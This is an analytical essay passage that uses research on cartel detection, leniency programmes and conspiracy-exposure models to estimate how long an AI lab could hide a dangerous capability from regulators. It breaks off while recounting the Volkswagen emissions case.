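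In their model, a cartel has a chance c of collapsing by itself each year and a chance d of the authority discovering it while it is active. It therefore survives the year with probability (1 − c)(1 − d). The authority may also discover a cartel that has just collapsed.

Harrington and Wei first suppose that c and d are the same for every cartel. The authority then discovers the same proportion of the remaining cartels each year, whatever their age, so the discovered cartels are an unbiased sample of all those that end. Both groups last 1/(c + d − cd) years on average, even though discovery cuts a cartel's life short.

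Even in this ideal case, durations can be used to estimate only the combined chance that a cartel collapses or is discovered, not the chance of discovery alone. Suppose that 15 percent of cartels end each year. If none collapse and the authority catches 15 percent a year, it eventually catches them all. If 14 percent collapse each year and the authority catches only 1 percent, and it is equally bad at discovering cartels that have just collapsed, then 93 percent are never found. The discovered cartels would have the same durations in both cases.

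So Bryant and Eckard's figure is an upper limit on the chance of detection, even if their sample is representative. Many economists have still used 15 percent as the chance that a cartel is caught, for instance when calculating how large fines should be. Harrington and Wei admit that one of them made the same mistake. A brief to an American appeals court claimed that such studies suggest more than two-thirds of cartel activity goes undetected. Harrington and Wei reject this claim too, because the duration data are compatible with almost any share.

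Estimates based on discovered cartels become biased when cartels differ. If cartels differ only in how easy they are to discover, these estimates understate how long cartels last. In a hypothetical example, every cartel has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, but half the cartels each have a 20 percent chance of being discovered each year and the other half a 2 percent chance. The easy-to-discover cartels last 3.6 years on average and the hard ones 8.5, so the true average is 6 years. But four in five discovered cartels are easy ones, so discovered cartels last only 4.5 years on average.

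If cartels differ only in how likely they are to collapse, the bias reverses. Fragile cartels tend to collapse before the authority discovers them, so the discovered cartels make cartels in general look longer-lived than they are.

Some of a lab's secrets are probably much easier to discover than others, since an incident can leave evidence outside the lab and an unused capability does not. If this is the main difference between them, estimates based on known cases will understate how long such secrets last.

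Harrington and Wei studied 224 discovered American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985, nearly all of which ended before the United States revised its leniency programme in 1993. These cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. Harrington and Wei estimated that this figure could be as much as 10 percent above the average for all cartels or 15 percent below it, which puts the true average between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. They also estimated that a cartel had a 17 percent chance of ending in a given year, through either collapse or discovery. Merino Troncoso repeated the analysis for Spain and got 16 percent, with a possible bias of nearly 20 percent in either direction.

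This is reassuring about duration, but less so about hidden cartels in general. The result depends on the mathematical form that Harrington and Wei assumed for the differences between cartels. They also excluded distributions in which a substantial group of cartels hardly ever collapse or get caught, because the average duration would then be infinite. Such cartels would be almost absent from any set of discovered cartels, yet they matter most to someone worried about secrecy. Harrington and Wei present their figures as an improvement on earlier ones, not as definitive.

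### When cartels had nothing to hide

One way to avoid selection bias is to study cartels from a time when they were legal. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Norway and Sweden once allowed cartels but required them to register with the government. The economists Ari Hyytinen, Frode Steen and Otto Toivanen used the Finnish register to study manufacturing from 1951 to 1990. According to Harrington and Wei, the three economists estimated that in a given year, an industry without a cartel had a 22 percent chance of forming one, and an existing cartel had a 4 percent chance of ending.

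If 4 percent of cartels end each year, they last 25 years on average. If that rate and the 22 percent formation rate both stayed constant, the share of industries with a cartel would settle at 0.22/(0.22 + 0.04), or about 85 percent. So cartels can be the normal state of an industry when they don't have to hide. Haucap, Heimeshoff and Schultz cite an estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 cartels in Germany at the end of the 1920s, when courts there enforced price-fixing contracts. Bryant and Eckard's model implies only 36 to 50 active price-fixing cartels in the United States at any one time, though that includes only the kind that authorities eventually catch.

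The countries and periods are too different for a direct comparison, and the gap has at least two possible explanations. The law may deter most cartels, or many more may exist than the authorities ever detect.

If American cartels collapsed as rarely as Finnish ones ended, at 4 percent a year, the authorities would have to discover about 14 percent a year to account for the rest of the American 17 percent. But illegal cartels can't ask a court to enforce their agreements, so they probably collapse more often than legal ones. The true detection rate is therefore probably below 14 percent, though we don't know how far below.

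### What these rates mean over a few months

Suppose, generously, that the true detection rate is 15 percent a year. The share of secrets still hidden after t years is then 0.85^t. It falls to one half after about 4.3 years, roughly the time from Labenz's tests of an early GPT-4 in late 2022 to the end of 2026. After three months, 96 percent of the secrets are still hidden (0.85^0.25 ≈ 0.96).

| Chance of discovery in a year | Found within 3 months | Found within 5 years | Time until half are found |
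|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 41% | 6.6 years |
| 15% | 4% | 56% | 4.3 years |
| 25% | 7% | 76% | 2.4 years |
| 94% | 50% | nearly all | 3 months |

The last row shows what an even chance of discovery within three months would require. Because a yearly chance can't exceed 100 percent, it is better to compare the underlying rates, λ. A yearly chance of 15 percent corresponds to a rate of 0.16, and an even chance within three months needs a rate of 2.8, about 17 times higher. Even starting from the Peruvian estimate, the rate would have to rise almost tenfold.

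Suppose a lab hid a dangerous capability for three to nine months, which Kokotajlo guesses is the typical delay before an announcement. If such secrets came out at a rate of 15 percent a year, the chance of discovery in that time would be between 4 and 12 percent. A regulator that relied on the secret coming out would nearly always learn of it too late to influence what the lab did during those months. This is the strongest support in the cartel data for the view that a secret could last long enough to matter.

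But these data don't show that labs' secrets come out this slowly. A lab's secret might be much harder to keep than a cartel's, and the stories of leaks from labs suggest that some are. The cartel research can't show whether lab secrets are 17 times harder to keep.

The calculation also applies the constant rate to a secret's first weeks, which the cartel studies hardly observe. Harrington and Wei rounded durations up to whole years, and the shortest cartel in García-Verdugo and colleagues' sample lasted 69 days. A secret might be unusually vulnerable that early, while people are still deciding who should know and whether they are comfortable with it. Cartel data would probably not show this, because a cartel that collapsed after a month would rarely appear in the records.

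A lab that repeatedly conceals capabilities is also more likely to be caught. If it hides ten capabilities for three months each, and the chances of discovery are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one comes out before its three months are up. That discovery might lead investigators to the others.

A large enough fine can deter a cartel even when detection is slow. García-Verdugo and colleagues use the rule that a fine deters a cartel if it is at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly detection rate. At their rate of 10.7 percent, the fine would have to be about nine times the yearly profit, or more if the true rate is lower. In principle, a government could deter labs in the same way, with penalties severe enough to make up for the small chance of imposing them. This would work only if the lab's silence broke a law and the lab still existed and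 could pay when the secret came out. If a lab took the risk anyway, the penalty wouldn't help the people harmed in the meantime.

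## Whether offering leniency makes cartel members confess

Every member of a cartel knows about it, so an authority can discover the cartel by persuading one of them to talk. Fines alone discourage confession because they turn a possible fine into a certain one for any company that confesses. Leniency removes that deterrent for the first company to report. Many companies have accepted the offer, but it is much harder to tell whether their confessions exposed cartels that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

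### How the programmes began

The US Department of Justice first offered leniency to companies in 1978. A company could escape criminal charges by reporting a cartel before an investigation had begun, but prosecutors decided case by case whether to grant leniency. Few companies took the risk of confessing, since they might only be giving prosecutors the evidence to convict them.

In August 1993 the Department made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel not yet under investigation. It also let companies apply during an investigation, as long as it could not yet prove its case, and protected directors and employees who cooperated. This protection matters because the managers who know about a cartel are often the ones running it, and they would be unlikely to advise their company to confess if confessing might send them to prison.

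*Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* (Spagnolo) calls what followed a "leniency revolution", in which the European Union and many other countries set up similar programmes. Scott Hammond, a senior official at the Department, said in 2001 that leniency applications had risen more than tenfold since the reform. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) quotes an earlier speech in which he said the programme had cracked more international cartels in five years than all the Department's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined.

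The EU's first programme, in 1996, was less predictable. A company that reported before an inquiry got 75 to 100 percent off its fine, and one that reported after an inquiry had opened, but before it had made much progress, got 50 to 75 percent off. In 2002 the European Commission made full immunity automatic for the first company to report and stopped excluding companies that had instigated the cartel. By 2024, 61 of the 66 jurisdictions that the OECD tracks had a leniency programme.

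### Why a company would report its own cartel

Suppose two firms, A and B, have been fixing prices. Each faces a fine of 100 if the authority learns of the cartel, except that the first to report pays nothing. Continuing to collude is worth 30 to each. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so it expects to pay 50. The table gives A's expected result, and B's is the same with the firms' roles swapped.

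| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent, 10% chance of being caught anyway | 20 | −100 |
| A stays silent, 40% chance of being caught anyway | −10 | −100 |
| A reports | 0 | −50 |

With a 10 percent chance of being caught, mutual silence is worth 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 20 to each firm. Reporting is worth 0, so if A trusts B to keep quiet, A does better by keeping quiet too, and the silence can last. With a 40 percent chance, mutual silence is worth 30 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so each firm does better by reporting, whatever the other does. The threshold is 30 percent, where the expected fine equals the value of continuing.

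Without leniency, a firm that reported would pay the full 100, so both would stay silent even at 40 percent. Leniency therefore leads firms to confess when they fear being caught, but they have little reason to confess if the authority rarely catches anyone by its own efforts.

Fear that the other firm will report can partly substitute for the risk of detection. Even if the authority never catches anyone unaided, A should report if it thinks the chance of B reporting is above 37.5 percent. That threshold falls to about 29 percent when the chance of being caught is 10 percent, and to 10 percent when the chance of being caught is 25 percent. So a cartel can survive leniency if its members trust one another, but they need more trust as detection improves.

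### Who should get leniency, and when

*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models an authority that first chooses which industries to review and then tries to prove its case. A firm's chance of being caught is the chance of a review multiplied by the chance that the authority then proves its case. The 10 percent in the example might come from a 25 percent chance of a review and a 40 percent chance that the authority then proves its case.

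Splitting the risk this way shows why timing matters. Before a review, a firm faces the same 10 percent risk it accepted when it joined the cartel, so it has no new reason to confess. Once the authority opens a review, the risk rises to 40 percent and confessing becomes attractive. Motta and Polo find that leniency has no effect in their model if it is available only before an inquiry opens, and they argue that authorities should offer it afterwards too. They also find that leniency fails if the authority has too few resources to make a conviction likely.

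Real firms sometimes confess before an inquiry, which the model rules out. Circumstances can change after a cartel forms, for example when a new manager arrives or a partner starts to look unreliable. Hinloopen and colleagues describe later models in which firms report early because they are unsure what their partners know or what will happen.

Spagnolo proposed a stronger incentive in 2004. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, he found that the ideal policy may be to pay the first firm to report a reward equal to the other members' fines. In the example, a firm that reported alone would gain 100, far more than the 20 or 30 it could get from silence, so the cartel would be unstable even if the authority never caught anyone on its own. The two firms couldn't profit by staging a cartel just to report it, because one firm's fine would fund the other's reward. Motta and Polo thought it generally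 politically unfeasible to reward firms that had colluded, though some countries do pay individuals who report.

Joseph Harrington's *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008) considers how leniency affects a firm that is thinking of cheating on its cartel. The firm can undercut its partners and report them at the same time, taking their customers and escaping the fine. Hinloopen and colleagues call this the "deviator amnesty effect". Harrington concluded that the authority should give full immunity to the first firm to report and none to the rest, to make cheating as tempting as possible.

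Motta and Polo had found in an earlier version of their model that limiting leniency to the first firm was not the best policy. Their result differs from Harrington's because they had a different aim. They wanted firms to cooperate once an inquiry had opened, which shortens the inquiry and frees the authority to start another, whereas Harrington wanted to make it harder for firms to trust each other in the first place. In a laboratory experiment that Hinloopen and colleagues describe, Jeong Yeol Kim and Charles Noussair found that extending immunity to more than one firm did not help prevent cartels, which slightly favours Harrington's rule.

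### What the case records show

If an authority uncovers more cartels after introducing leniency, either it has become better at finding them or there are more to find. *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) points out that an effective policy can also leave the number of convictions unchanged, because there are fewer cartels and the authority catches a larger share of them.

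A hypothetical country has 100 active cartels. Each year 20 new ones form, 10 collapse and the authority catches 10. Leniency then doubles the yearly chance of catching a cartel from 10 to 20 percent. In the first year the authority catches 20. If 20 cartels still form each year, their number eventually falls to about 67 and the authority catches about 13 a year. If leniency also deters some firms, so that only 15 cartels form each year, their number eventually falls to 50. The authority then catches 10 a year, the same as before the reform, even though there are half as many cartels.

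A successful leniency programme should produce a burst of cases followed by a decline. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in all the cartel charges that the US Department of Justice brought over 20 years spanning the 1993 reform. Lapenta (2023) reports in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, that Miller found discoveries rose immediately after the reform and soon fell back to their earlier level. The result held when he allowed for the state of the economy, the Department's antitrust budget and the size of fines.

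In the imaginary country, better detection alone would leave the yearly number of cases higher than before. A fall back to the old level therefore suggests that fewer cartels were forming, which is how Miller interpreted it. But new cartels might instead have become better at hiding, and Miller's data can't fully rule this out because they cover only discovered cartels.

The European evidence is weaker. *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) examined 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations were about a year and a half shorter under the 1996 leniency programme, and fines were higher. But the study found no increase in the number of cartels detected and no sign that the programme was destabilising them. The Commission seems to have got better evidence about cartels that it might have found anyway.

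One explanation is that the 1996 programme offered too little, since a firm that reported first could not be sure of full immunity until 2002. Hinloopen and colleagues cite a study of the Commission's decisions from 2000 to 2011, which found that the 2002 reform increased the number of firms reporting themselves.

Harrington and Chang proposed looking at the age of discovered cartels as well as their number. An effective policy first destroys the least stable cartels, which tend to be short-lived, so the cartels that the authority discovers in the next few years should be older on average. Later, the average should fall again as stronger enforcement shortens the lives of the remaining cartels.

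In *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, Zhou (2011) applied this test to 126 cartels that the Commission had discovered since 1985. Their average duration rose immediately after the 2002 reform, as Harrington and Chang had predicted, whereas Brenner had found no such rise after 1996. Only five of these cartels had formed after the reform, so Zhou studied the long-run effect using American data, which included 40 cartels formed after the 1993 reform there. Durations may also have risen because leniency exposed older cartels, as it may have done in Peru, in which case the rise wouldn't show that there were fewer cartels.

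A more basic problem is that Europe changed its rules everywhere at once, so researchers had no similar group of countries without the reform for comparison. Hinloopen and colleagues add that authorities decide few cartel cases each year and that researchers often study the same ones. Several papers that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Overall, the field studies support the view that leniency helps authorities prove cases, and probably helps them find more cartels when immunity is automatic. They provide less evidence on how many cartels leniency prevents.

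### Experiments with students

In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. Participants, usually undergraduates, act as firms and earn money according to their firm's profits. The researchers randomly assign groups to a market with either leniency or ordinary enforcement. The table shows how leniency affected the number of cartels in several experiments that Hinloopen and colleagues compare.

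| Experiment | Firms in each market | Chance of detection without a report | Significantly fewer cartels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apesteguia and others, 2007 | 3 | 0% | No |
| Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Bigoni and others, 2012 | 2 | 10% | Yes |
| Hinloopen and Onderstal, 2014 (auctions) | 3 | 15% | No |
| Bigoni and others, 2015 | 2 | 0% or 2% | Yes |
| Chowdhury and Wandschneider, 2018 | 3 | 10% | Yes |
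| Chowdhury and Wandschneider, 2018 | 3 | 20% | No |
| Andres and others, 2021 | 3 | 10% | No |

Apesteguia and his colleagues found significantly lower prices under leniency, but not significantly fewer cartels. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment, the first firm to report escaped the fine and the second paid half. Prices and the number of cartels both fell.

The most surprising result comes from the 2015 experiment by Bigoni and her colleagues, in which leniency worked even when nobody would have caught the cartel without a report. The players must have feared that the others would report them. This qualifies the idea that leniency depends on independent detection, though the authority still had to be able to impose a fine once somebody reported.

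Chowdhury and Wandschneider found leniency more effective when detection was unlikely but the fine was high than when detection was likely and the fine was low. The two-firm example suggests why. With no independent detection and a fine of 100, A should report if it thinks B is more than 37.5 percent likely to report. If the fine is 300, the threshold drops to about 17 percent, because A loses much more if only B reports. Hinloopen and colleagues also describe a study of 132 cartels that the Commission punished between 1996 and 2020. It found that members were more likely to report themselves when they expected higher fines, but ringleaders were less likely to.

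But the experiments probably exaggerate how much firms distrust each other. Leniency had less effect when participants could talk freely than when researchers restricted what they could say, and the 2021 experiment, which allowed open communication, found no significant reduction in cartels. Real conspirators can talk privately, and many have known each other for years. Some experiments suggest that the cartels that survive leniency are more resilient, perhaps because only the most trusting groups collude.

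### Confessions that come late

Many firms confess when little about their cartel is still secret. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, studied 16 years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. Others come forward only once an investigation is under way.

The two-firm example predicts some of this. Once a cartel has ended, a firm no longer gives up the 30 from continued collusion by confessing. Silence then costs it 10 in expected fines, while reporting first costs nothing, so even a small chance of being caught would make it confess. The example doesn't explain why firms wait so long after the collapse. They may prefer to stay silent until something, such as an inquiry into a related product, makes detection seem more likely.

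A late confession can still give an authority the evidence for a conviction, and the prospect that any former member might talk years later makes joining a cartel riskier. But it doesn't help the customers who overpaid while the cartel was active, except perhaps in claiming compensation. Counts of leniency applications therefore overstate how well leniency reveals secrets in time to act on them.

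The same caution applies to the share of cases that begin with a leniency application. Lapenta cites a review which found that all but two of the Commission cartel investigations that led to a decision between 2006 and 2017 began with a firm seeking immunity. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications. These figures show how much authorities rely on confessions, but not how many of the cartels were still active or how many the authorities would have found later without help.

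### Whether leniency makes collusion cheaper

Firms know about leniency when they decide whether to form a cartel, so the prospect of a discount could make them more willing to take the risk. Motta and Polo show how this could happen. Suppose, as before, that the chance of a review is 25 percent and the chance of a conviction after one is 40 percent. Firms that never confess expect to pay 10 each. Suppose also that the authority lets every firm that cooperates after a review opens pay 30 instead of 100. If the members agree in advance to confess whenever a review opens, each expects to pay only 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, so leniency makes their cartel cheaper to run.

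Motta and Polo nevertheless conclude that an authority with limited resources should offer leniency. In their model, confessions interrupt more cartels and shorten investigations, and these benefits outweigh the encouragement to collude. Offering leniency only to the first firm to confess reduces that encouragement. If the first of the two firms escapes the fine and the other pays 100, each expects to pay 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 when both plan to confess, which is more than it would expect to pay if both kept silent.

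There is some evidence that firms exploit generous rules. Catarina Marvão examined all Commission cartel cases from 1996 to 2014 and found that repeat offenders received larger fine reductions, which might mean that firms learn to use the programme. Other researchers found that firms in countries that adopted effective leniency programmes bought more minority stakes in other domestic firms, possibly to strengthen the trust that leniency had weakened, since a firm that owns part of a rival has less to gain by harming it. Hinloopen and colleagues, who report both studies, also describe an experiment in which offering leniency for a second cartel led to more collusion when fines were low.

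So this objection is a good reason to keep fines high and reserve full immunity for the first firm to confess. It is a good reason to abolish leniency only if the authority is unwilling to do either.

### Why applications fell

After years of growth, leniency applications dropped. Lapenta reports that they fell by 58 percent in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65 percent across the 51 jurisdictions with complete data. The pandemic added to the decline by preventing authorities from searching offices, but applications in 2019 were already 42 percent below their 2015 level.

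Leniency applications have since partly recovered. In the OECD's latest figures, which exclude the United States, applications fell by 46 percent in 2020 and then grew for three years, including by 58 percent in 2023. The OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016. They fell again in 2024, by 20 percent. The yearly changes imply that applications in 2024 were still more than a third below their 2015 level.

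Many competition lawyers and businesses blame private damages claims for the decline in leniency applications. Leniency cancels the fine, but customers can still sue for what they overpaid. A firm that has confessed is an easy target because it rarely appeals against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it before it does against the other cartel members. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, has named private claims as a possible cause of the decline, along with the cost of applying in many countries with different rules. The EU adopted a directive in 2014 that made it easier for victims to claim.

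The decline in leniency applications only loosely matches the timing of the new rules on damages. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries with many applications and found that applications fell in most of them after they introduced the rules. In some, however, the decline had started earlier, and in others applications recovered after a short drop. The United States had a similar decline without recently changing its rules on damages. In a laboratory experiment, private claims reduced the number of applications, but not by a statistically significant amount.

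Governments have also tried to protect firms that confess. Since 2004, a successful leniency applicant in the United States has been liable only for the actual damage instead of three times as much. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found mixed views on how well this worked. In the EU, an applicant normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers, and claimants cannot obtain its confession through the courts.

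A more hopeful explanation is that leniency has deterred so many cartels that fewer are left to report. Lapenta considers this too optimistic, because some European and American studies suggest that a high share of cartels go undetected and that this share has hardly changed in decades. Those estimates also rest on strong assumptions.

Leniency may also have weakened its own incentive to confess. Applications bring authorities a steady supply of cases that need relatively little detective work, and an authority with a fixed budget may search less for other cartels as a result. Firms eventually notice that an undetected cartel will probably stay undetected unless someone confesses, so they have less reason to confess first. Lapenta summarises a later model by Harrington and Chang in which leniency reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays as strong, but can increase it if the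 authority shifts too many resources to cases with an applicant.

Recent figures show that authorities differ in how much they rely on confessions. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) found that leniency applicants triggered 11 percent of enforcement actions in 2025, while complaints triggered 32 percent and the authorities' own initiative 25 percent. The trigger for another 29 percent was unknown. These figures include cases about the abuse of market power, where leniency has no role. For cartels alone, JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* reports that leniency applications started all three British cases that year and two of the European Commission's three. In one of the Commission's cases, over car starter batteries, the firm that reported the cartel avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion.

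The Commission's director for cartels described the volume of applications as "healthy". Even so, an authority that depends on applicants for nearly all its cases can't tell whether a year with few applications means there are fewer cartels or cartel members are more loyal to each other. Lapenta recommends combining leniency with methods that don't require a confession, such as screening bids for suspicious patterns, partly because these methods would give firms a reason to confess.

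## How far the comparison with cartels holds for an AI lab

A cartel member confesses partly because it fears another member will confess first. A lab that hides a dangerous capability has no partner that might confess first. The two kinds of secret also differ in whether the law forbids them, whom they hurt and how many people know them. Some of these differences would make a lab's secret last longer than a cartel's, and others would make it come out sooner.

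### One firm, and often no offence

With the numbers from the earlier two-firm example, a lab acting alone would confess only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 30 percent, no matter how little it trusted anyone else.

A cartel can also end because a member breaks the agreement, but a lab keeping a secret has no agreement with rivals to break. Harrington and Wei's estimate that a cartel has a 17 percent chance of ending each year includes cartels that end this way.

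Employees could still race to report if the law offered immunity or money to the first who did. But immunity attracts only people who have broken a law, and a researcher who keeps quiet about a model's hacking skills often hasn't. A regulator who hears about it may also have no case to bring. This also makes the secret likely to last longer.

However, people may be more careless with a secret that is legal to keep. Price-fixers know that one remark could convict them, so they have good reason to meet privately and keep no notes. Lab employees may be less careful about discussing a lawful secret with a friend or a future employer. Lawful secrets could therefore spread more easily as gossip but reach regulators less often.

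### What outsiders can notice

Outsiders sometimes discover a cartel from its effects. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) describes how the European Commission found a stainless steel cartel after buyers complained about a sharp rise in prices. Salespeople may become suspicious when a manager tells them not to bid for certain customers. Economists can also look for odd patterns in prices. Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye studied the bids of 11 companies for road maintenance contracts in three American states and found two pairs whose bids did not fit their model of honest competition.

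A cartel has to affect prices or sales to make money, and outsiders can notice those effects. A hidden capability doesn't have to affect anything customers pay for. If a lab sells one model and keeps a stronger one to itself, its customers still get the product they bought. They have no overcharge to complain about or damages to claim, which makes the secret easier to keep.

This changes once an attack leaves evidence outside the lab, or once millions of users try things the lab's testers never thought of. Even purely internal use might show up as an unusually fast run of new products, though outsiders would struggle to tell why the lab had sped up. A lab's secret may therefore be safer than a cartel's before anyone uses the capability and much less safe afterwards. The constant yearly detection rate in most of the cartel studies would describe both periods poorly.

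Competitors also limit how long a lab can hide a capability, because they may develop it themselves. OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability about four months later. About four months also passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's pause on Astra over cyber concerns. In both cases the second company knew what the first had achieved. It might have taken longer without that knowledge, which gives labs one reason to keep a new capability secret.

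When a rival catches up and announces the capability, regulators can guess that the first lab probably has it too. But the rival may also prefer to keep quiet. Two labs could then hide the same capability without agreeing to, and neither would have evidence against the other. Even if every rival announced its discoveries immediately, a lab with a four-month lead could keep a capability secret for four months, which is within the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guesses labs usually hold capabilities back. So competition probably prevents a secret from lasting as long as a typical cartel, but it could still last too long for a regulator who needs to act within weeks.

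### The staff

Cartel managers mostly collude for money. Lab employees are also well paid and have shares to lose, but many joined partly because they believed AI was dangerous and wanted to make it safe. That commitment could make an employee more likely to talk, if they see concealment as a betrayal of the lab's purpose, or less likely, if they believe their lab has to stay ahead of less careful rivals and that exposing it would do more harm than good.

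The number of employees who know a secret might matter more than their motives. Kokotajlo's figure of a few dozen people and Aschenbrenner's figure of thousands lead to very different predictions about how long the secret would last.

### A formula for how secrets fail

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how the chance of exposure depends on the number of people involved. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come out. His formula for a group of constant size is:

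L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that any one person reveals the secret in a year, whether on purpose or by accident, N is the number of people who know it, and φ is the chance that at least one of them reveals it in a year. Grimes treats φ as the average number of fatal leaks per year. L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals:

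- PRISM, the National Security Agency's programme for collecting internet data, which Edward Snowden exposed after about 6 years. Grimes counted the agency's 30,000 staff as insiders.
- The Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. It came out 25 years after the study had become clearly unethical, and Grimes counted 6,700 insiders.
- Unsound forensic science at the FBI, which came out 6 years after a scientist there, Frederic Whitehurst, began complaining to his superiors. Grimes counted 500 insiders.

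He assumed that each secret had reached an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, φ was therefore ln 2 divided by 6, or about 0.116 a year. Dividing that by 30,000 people gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee figure is almost the same, but the FBI figure is about 60 times as high, at 245 in a million. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to three sizes of group.

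| People who know | Out within 1 year, lowest p | Out within 1 year, highest p | Out within 5 years, lowest p | Out within 5 years, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 32% | 4% | 86% |

Over three months, even the highest p gives only a 0.1 percent chance of exposure for 20 people, 1.2 percent for 200 and 9 percent for 2,000. If these rates applied to a lab, a small team could keep a secret almost indefinitely, and a large one would probably keep it for a few months.

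### What is wrong with the formula

Grimes had to correct his paper within weeks. The original formula is valid only if the same number of people know throughout, but he also applied it to groups that shrink as members die. In one example, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. A reader posting as nmrqip pointed out the error three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced tφ with ∫φ dt, the sum of φ over time, and used this version again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The results for groups of constant size did not change, so the table still follows from his method. In any case, a lab can't shrink the group by moving people to other projects,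 because they still know the secret.

Another flaw affects groups of constant size too. φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the formula never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure within a year (1 − e^(−1)), or 22 percent within three months, however many people know the secret. This hardly matters for small groups, but it makes the formula useless for working out when a large group would leak quickly. A simpler version, in which the secret survives t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), avoids the problem.

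The more serious criticisms concern how Grimes estimated p from three cases. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, the same selection bias that affects the cartel studies. If many other secrets never came out, the true p is lower. The three cases also have little in common, and one was never fully hidden, since the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals.

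Grimes's headcounts, by contrast, lower his estimate of p. He deliberately counted everyone at the National Security Agency, although far fewer people would have known about PRISM, to get a low p and so favour the conspirators. If only 300 people knew, p would be about 100 times higher. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's criticism that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Whitehurst, for example, revealed fraud in which he had taken no part. This makes the cases a poor guide to how often conspirators confess, but may make them more relevant to a lab, where the most likely informant is perhaps someone who learns of the concealment without having chosen it.

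Because p is so uncertain, it is more useful to work out how high it would have to be for a secret to have an even chance of coming out within three months. In the simpler version, the yearly p would have to be about 13 percent if 20 people know, 1.4 percent if 200 know and 0.14 percent if 2,000 know. The 0.14 percent figure is only about six times the FBI rate, and seems quite plausible given how freely people at AI labs have talked, while 13 percent is more than 500 times the FBI rate. So the argument that labs leak too much to keep secrets is much stronger for a secret shared across a whole company than for one kept by a single team.

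### Why more witnesses may not mean more reports

Grimes's formula assumes that each person decides independently. But people who know that others have seen the same thing may wait for someone else to act, which psychologists call the bystander effect.

In an experiment published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to seek help in an emergency when they thought others could hear it too. Students talked over an intercom, and one of the voices, which was a recording, seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62 percent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 percent of those who thought there were four.

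The victim needs at least one person to go for help. If two people each have a 62 percent chance of acting and decide separately, the chance that at least one acts is 86 percent. With five people at 31 percent each, it is 84 percent. Both figures are almost the same as the chance that a lone witness acts, so the extra witnesses would have made hardly any difference.

Game theory gives a similar result. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts loses something by it. Suppose an employee who reports loses half of what they would gain from the secret coming out. If all employees report with the same probability and are indifferent between reporting and staying silent, the chance that nobody else reports must be one half for each of them. With two employees, each reports with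 a probability of 50 percent, and the chance that somebody does is 75 percent. With 20, each reports with a probability of 3.6 percent, and the chance that somebody does falls to 52 percent. With 200, it is just over 50 percent. Under Grimes's assumptions, by contrast, exposure would be nearly ten times as likely with 200 people as with 20.

Real employees don't all reason alike, and one unusually determined person is enough to expose a secret. The bystander effect also seems weaker outside psychology experiments. In a 2019 study, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security camera footage of 219 public fights and arguments in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. But people watching a fight can see whether anyone else has intervened, while a lab employee can't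 tell whether a colleague has already gone to a regulator in confidence and may assume that someone has.

Employees in a company can also report a problem to a manager, and may then feel that they have done their duty even if the manager does nothing. This happened repeatedly at Volkswagen.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen resembles an AI lab in several ways that a cartel doesn't. It was a single company, it hid what its own product could do, and its customers did not know anything was wrong. Volkswagen later agreed on a detailed account of the facts with the US Department of Justice as part of its guilty plea.

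In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realised that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet new American pollution limits and sell well. They wrote software that recognised the standard emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars could emit 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some engineers objected that autumn, with their supervisors' support. In November, the head of engine development listened to their objections, decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

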